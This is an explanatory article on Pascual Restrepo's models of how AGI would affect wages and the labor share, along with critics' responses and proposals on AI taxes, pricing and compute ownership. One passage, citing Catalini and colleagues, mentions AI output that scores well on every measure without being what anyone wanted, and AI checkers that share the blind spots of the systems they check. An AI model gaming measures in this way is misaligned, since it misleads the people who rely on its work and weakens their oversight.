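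The proof assumes that workers earn what they add to output and that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone requires farmland that could also be used for data centers, moving people there takes land away from the AGI economy, and the comparison fails. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of people collectively, but a worker who owns no land could still end up poorer.

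Both podcast hosts were unconvinced. Benzell thought a very powerful AI might use up the resources people need before they could start their own economy. He also noted that investors might build robots instead of the tools that make people productive, an effect the model leaves out because compute is its only form of capital. Even so, he saw about a 70 percent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

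Another problem is that Restrepo's guarantee compares the AGI economy with one in which computers have automated nothing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the formal comment on the paper, doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the jagged transition above, total wages drop from 30 to 10 when computers learn the second task. The guarantee still holds, because the total was 5 before computers automated any work, but workers would have just lost two thirds of their income. The paper accepts that total wages can fall suddenly along the way, so it already concedes much of this objection.

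Restrepo's analysis deals less fully with politics. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to stop workers from being paid what they add to output. Restrepo assumes throughout that competition sets pay. He suggests ways to share the income from compute, but does not model who would have the power to adopt or block them.

Pethokoukis (2025), a writer on growth and technology, was more cheerful in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, calling the paper "basically a good news story of AI abundance, not AI apocalypse". That is fair for total income, which grows without limit in the model. But in the same model, someone who lives on wages alone gets at best a higher wage that eventually stops growing.

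### Work that only people can do

The prediction about the labor share depends on computers being able to do every bottleneck task. If computers could never do the second task in the example, output would be the square root of 10*Q*. Once compute passed 10, wages would grow along with output, and labor would keep half of all income forever.

Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that compute cannot replace, because people watch it for the human struggle. They concede that this may not matter much for growth, since output can still grow without limit if AI can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for growth. They propose using that condition as a looser definition of AGI, which would keep most of the paper's insights. Human-only work could undermine the conclusions about wages only if it is also a bottleneck.

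Restrepo doubts that work people value for cultural reasons is a bottleneck, because athletes and artists compete with AI-generated entertainment. Even if everyone considered some art infinitely valuable, he says, it would support rising wages for only a select few. This point is persuasive about who would gain, but if a few stars collected a large part of national income, the labor share would still be well above zero.

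Benzell's example was a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a *kohen*, a member of the priestly family. The *kohen* must be human, but if the fee and the number of births stayed fixed, these payments would become a smaller share of a growing economy unless silver kept getting more expensive.

Changing tastes pose a harder problem. The model assumes constant returns in what people enjoy as well as in what they produce. Thompson and colleagues point out that spending patterns change as people get richer, with more money going to healthcare, education and entertainment, for example. If rich societies keep shifting their spending towards services provided by people, labor could retain a substantial share of income. Thompson and colleagues also note that some people work because they find it fulfilling, and full automation would take that away.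 Restrepo's paper discusses the loss of purpose at the end but leaves changing tastes out of the model.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". They think the true limit on growth is people's capacity to check what AI systems have done. Companies that deploy AI without these checks may produce output that scores well on every measure but isn't what anyone wanted. In Restrepo's terms, checking is one more bottleneck task, and the first premise implies that computers will learn to do it. Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checking another AI is likely to share its blind spots. That is a good reason to expect human checkers to be valuable for some time, but it would keep the labor share up permanently only if the problem persisted through every future improvement in AI.

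### How fast compute could overtake people

Thompson and colleagues also object that the paper takes the growth of compute as given. They report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. These figures are old and cover general-purpose processors. The parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language model training as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware.

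Slow progress alone would not contradict Restrepo, because his compute-binding transition can last any length of time. The conclusion changes if building more compute stops being profitable, which Thompson and colleagues consider possible. If compute in the example stopped growing at 360, the labor share would settle at 10 percent.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If replicating a person's work takes about as much compute as the brain uses, the labor share could stay high for decades after AGI arrives. Lichtenberg gave 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, which is wrong by a factor of about eight billion and would mean that today's computers already have a thousand times the capacity of humanity.

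The labor share would then fall quickly. Its maximum is 50 percent when total compute equals that of all human brains, and 1 percent when compute is 99 times larger. At the average pace since 1980, about a thousandfold every 22 years, compute would reach that level in roughly 50 to 70 years. Benzell nevertheless gave less than a 10 percent chance that the labor share would drop below 1 percent within a century of AGI, though he thought a fall to between 5 and 20 percent very likely. He doubted the first premise rather than the arithmetic, because he thought some work will always require a person.

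*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a different kind of model that is more useful for the next few years. It includes unemployment, which Restrepo leaves out. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Workers' share of income drops from 60 percent to 45 percent, and almost 20 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

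## Proposals on the pace, price and ownership of AI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo writes that a "central policy question" is how to help workers through a jagged transition, in which new algorithms suddenly cut the wages of the people they replace. He had already studied versions of that question in papers on automation and trade. His advice varies with the setting. He has supported taxes on automation in some papers but opposed a tax on AI in another, where he assumes that AI companies already charge too much.

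### Taxes and the direction of technology

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that companies can develop AI either to replace workers or to create new tasks for them. A school, for example, could use software to track how each pupil learns and hire more teachers to act on the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo think companies focus too much on replacing workers, partly because American taxes encourage it.

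Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera, then a graduate student at MIT, estimated the size of that reward in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). According to Sara Brown's article for MIT's business school, they found that the United States has taxed labor at about 25 percent on average over the last few decades, but taxed equipment, software and buildings at an average of only 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' summary of the paper puts the rate on labor above 28.5 percent. The gap is large either way, but its exact size depends on what one counts as a tax on work.

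Suppose a worker would do a task for $30 after tax, and a machine would use $36 worth of resources to do it. A 25 percent tax raises the firm's cost for the worker to $40, while a 5 percent tax raises its cost for the machine to about $37.90. The firm buys the machine, although the worker would have cost society less.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. If 60 percent of the population works, the employment rate would rise by 2.4 percentage points, about twelve times the national loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to robots. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from making people cheaper to hire rather than from preventing automation.

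If the government could make only modest changes, employment would rise by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. In that case, the three economists would also tax automation separately, because the last tasks that firms automate save them little money but still displace workers. The tax would apply only to machines that take over tasks, so a government could lower taxes on other capital at the same time.

One of their proposed fixes was to cut back bonus depreciation, which lets businesses deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately instead of over its useful life. A 2017 law raised the immediate deduction to 100 percent and then, from 2023, reduced it by 20 percentage points a year. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. This includes the servers in data centers, so US policy has moved in the opposite direction from their proposal.

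BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* reported the economists' argument that historical evidence shows investors and workers have "fairly comparable" responses to taxes. Much of their result depends on this, because a low tax on capital would make sense if investors responded far more strongly than workers, as the usual case for it assumes.

Two Washington think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the Tax Foundation, made other objections. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates and predicted that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Restrepo's own review of the field partly supports this prediction, since automation raises average wages in competitive markets with plentiful capital. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the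 Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objected that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do something else productive. That is true, but the dispute is about how many displaced workers find such work, and research on robots suggests that many in exposed areas did not.

### Slowing a technology down

Even a technology that eventually benefits everyone can hurt people who cannot change jobs quickly. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Restrepo asked when a government should slow the adoption of such a technology. Lehr, now an economist at the International Monetary Fund, was then at Boston University with Restrepo.

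The argument depends on how fast people leave a declining job. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, use a rate of 4 percent a year, based on their earlier estimates. At that rate, of 100 people in the job today, 82 remain after five years and 67 after ten. All 100 lose if the technology cuts wages immediately, whereas a ten-year delay gives a third of them time to move first.

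Delay also makes consumers wait longer for cheaper products. But a small tax prevents only technology purchases that were barely worth making, so it costs the economy very little and noticeably helps the workers it protects. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend a temporary tax that the government reduces as workers move. With 4 percent of workers moving each year, the number left to protect halves about every 17 years, so the tax could last for decades. The right tax may still be small. For AI that does a job at half a worker's cost, they later calculated an initial tax of 7 percent in the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1 percent in the best-paid ones, falling to zero in the long run.

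Lehr and Restrepo applied their formulas to the automation of routine jobs, to Chinese imports and to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990, which they think should have been more gradual. The formulas account for the risk that protection weakens workers' incentive to leave declining jobs. They also account for income taxes and assistance programs, which already cover some of the workers' losses.

Critics doubt that a government could use such a policy well. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) argues that no one in the 19th century could have taxed electrification in a way that helped workers: "except in theory, the idea is absurd". It recommends helping people adjust and share in the benefits instead. A government can see which factories compete with Chinese imports, but it would struggle to predict which jobs a general-purpose technology will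 affect.

But helping people adjust may require more time. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with a limited number of retraining places. Faster adoption of AI displaces the same number of workers in total, but more of them need retraining at once, and some leave the labor force for good. Slowing adoption and retraining workers would then complement each other.

### How an AI company should set its price

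In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo turn from governments to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic claim to pursue social goals as well as profit, and Lehr and Restrepo examine what prices those goals imply. Restrepo advises Anthropic and disclosed this on the paper's first page.

The company in the model is the only seller of an AI that does the same work as people with a certain skill. It values three things: its profits, the welfare of households (with more weight on poorer ones), and the wages of workers who now earn less than before AI. Its best price *P* satisfies:

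(*P* − *MC*)/*P* = *M*/ε, where *M* = 1 − μ + *D* + *S*

Here *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit of AI work, and ε is the percentage by which demand for the AI falls when its price rises by 1 percent. A company that cares only about profit sets *M* to 1, which gives the standard rule for a monopolist. The weight on public welfare, μ, lowers the price because more people benefit when AI is cheap. *D*, for distribution, raises the price if the AI competes with poorer workers and lowers it if the AI competes with richer ones. *S* reflects the wish to avoid disrupting wages and always raises the price. Both *D* and *S* shrink as workers move to other jobs.

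Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 US occupations, assuming AI could do each job at half the cost. They set μ at 0.5, so the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The table applies their markups to a task that a worker does for $20 and AI does for $10.

| Who sets the price | Price at first | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Company that values only profit | $13.20 | $15.00 |
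| Company that also values total welfare | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Company that also values equality and stable wages, low-paid job | $13.30 | $12.00 |
| The same company, high-paid job | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Government planner, low-paid job | $10.70 | $10.00 |
| Government planner, high-paid job | under $10.10 | $10.00 |

The profit-seeking company raises its price over time because the workers who compete with it leave. A company that balanced profit only against stable wages would at first charge more than the profit-seeking one, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers.

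Low prices also cut the pay of people who stay in the job. AI and workers do identical work and earn the same price for it, so a worker's pay falls from $20 to $13.20 under the profit-seeking company and to $11.50 under the one that values total welfare. Lehr and Restrepo accept the lower price because buyers gain much more than workers and the company lose. With their numbers, for each hour worked before AI, the drop from $13.20 to $11.50 costs workers $1.70 and the company about $1.50 in profit, while buyers gain about $7.30. Buyers gain this much because they purchase about five times as much of the work as they did before AI. That increase depends on the assumption that a 1 percent price cut raises purchases by 3 percent. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate of 2.1 percent for broader groups of occupations, which would make the gain smaller.

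Protecting low-paid jobs is also a poor way to help poor households. The average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households earn no wages at all. Even a company with ten times the concern for equality implied by the US tax system would add only about one percentage point to its markup in the lowest-paid jobs. This is a good argument against using AI prices to fight poverty, but it leaves cashiers who lose income without compensation. Lehr and Restrepo show that a company has less reason to hold AI back when taxes and the safety net redistribute more, so their advice works best where the government already protects people who lose income.

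They also say their conclusion contradicts proposals to tax AI. The case for temporary taxes in *Optimal Gradualism* assumes an economy that is initially efficient, where a small tax does little harm. But a monopolist has already raised the price by 32 percent, far more than the planner's 7 percent, so a tax would only do more harm.

The argument weakens when companies compete. With the same numbers, the initial markup would be about 7.6 percent with four identical companies and about 6 percent with five, below what the planner would choose for low-paid jobs. A small tax on AI in those jobs would make sense again. Since several companies already sell comparable AI models, this exception may matter more in practice than the main result. The conclusion is convenient for Anthropic on taxes but not on prices, since Lehr and Restrepo advise a company with market power not to use that power.

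Athey and Scott Morton (2025) agree in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that high AI prices do harm, but they would not rely on the seller to fix the problem. In their model, a monopolist charges customers for both access and use. If only one fee is capped, the monopolist raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton consider regulating both, together with policies that help displaced workers find jobs.

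### Who owns the compute

Cheap AI does little for people without an income, and in the AGI model almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo names a universal income as one way to share it, and making compute a public resource, much like land, and distributing its earnings as another. He gives each proposal one sentence and does not specify a tax rate, a payment or an institution.

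Under a universal income, data centers could stay privately owned, and people would depend on legislators to keep taxing the owners. Public ownership would give people a direct claim on the returns. Alaska similarly pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded state fund.

Restrepo's model leaves plenty of income to share. In the earlier example of ten workers and 3,960 units of compute, output is 1,000 and each worker earns 1. A 20 percent tax on the income from compute would raise enough to pay each worker another 19.8. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model can't be used to estimate how much investment such a tax would discourage. He also leaves open what happens to people in countries with few data centers, whose governments would have little compute to tax or own.

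Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that profits from AI could pay for a universal basic income worth 11 percent of GDP without new taxes once AI became about five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. In the United States, 11 percent of GDP is roughly $10,000 per person a year, which would not replace a typical wage.

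Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, prefers wider private ownership. Lichtenberg reported that Fink suggested expanded retirement investing and tokenization, which divides assets into digital shares that people can trade. BlackRock would benefit from both. Fink also says 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets, and people with nothing to invest would need someone to give them their first shares.

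Restrepo's worries about AGI go beyond income. In October 2025 he wrote that work had given people "the sense that they would be missed" as well as an income, and that AGI would break this connection. Neither of his proposals for sharing income would restore it.

### Restrepo's views and Acemoglu's

Acemoglu and Restrepo have written so much together that readers can easily mistake Acemoglu's opinions for Restrepo's. Acemoglu alone testified about excessive automation to the House Budget Committee in September 2020, as BloombergQuint reported. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which Acemoglu also wrote alone, forecast that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

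In September 2025, Restrepo and Lehr wrote that the "most pro-social course of action" for an AI monopolist is to refrain from exploiting its market power, except in the very short run. In October, Restrepo concluded from his argument about a no-AGI zone that AGI "cannot make us collectively worse off". He did not predict when AGI would arrive.
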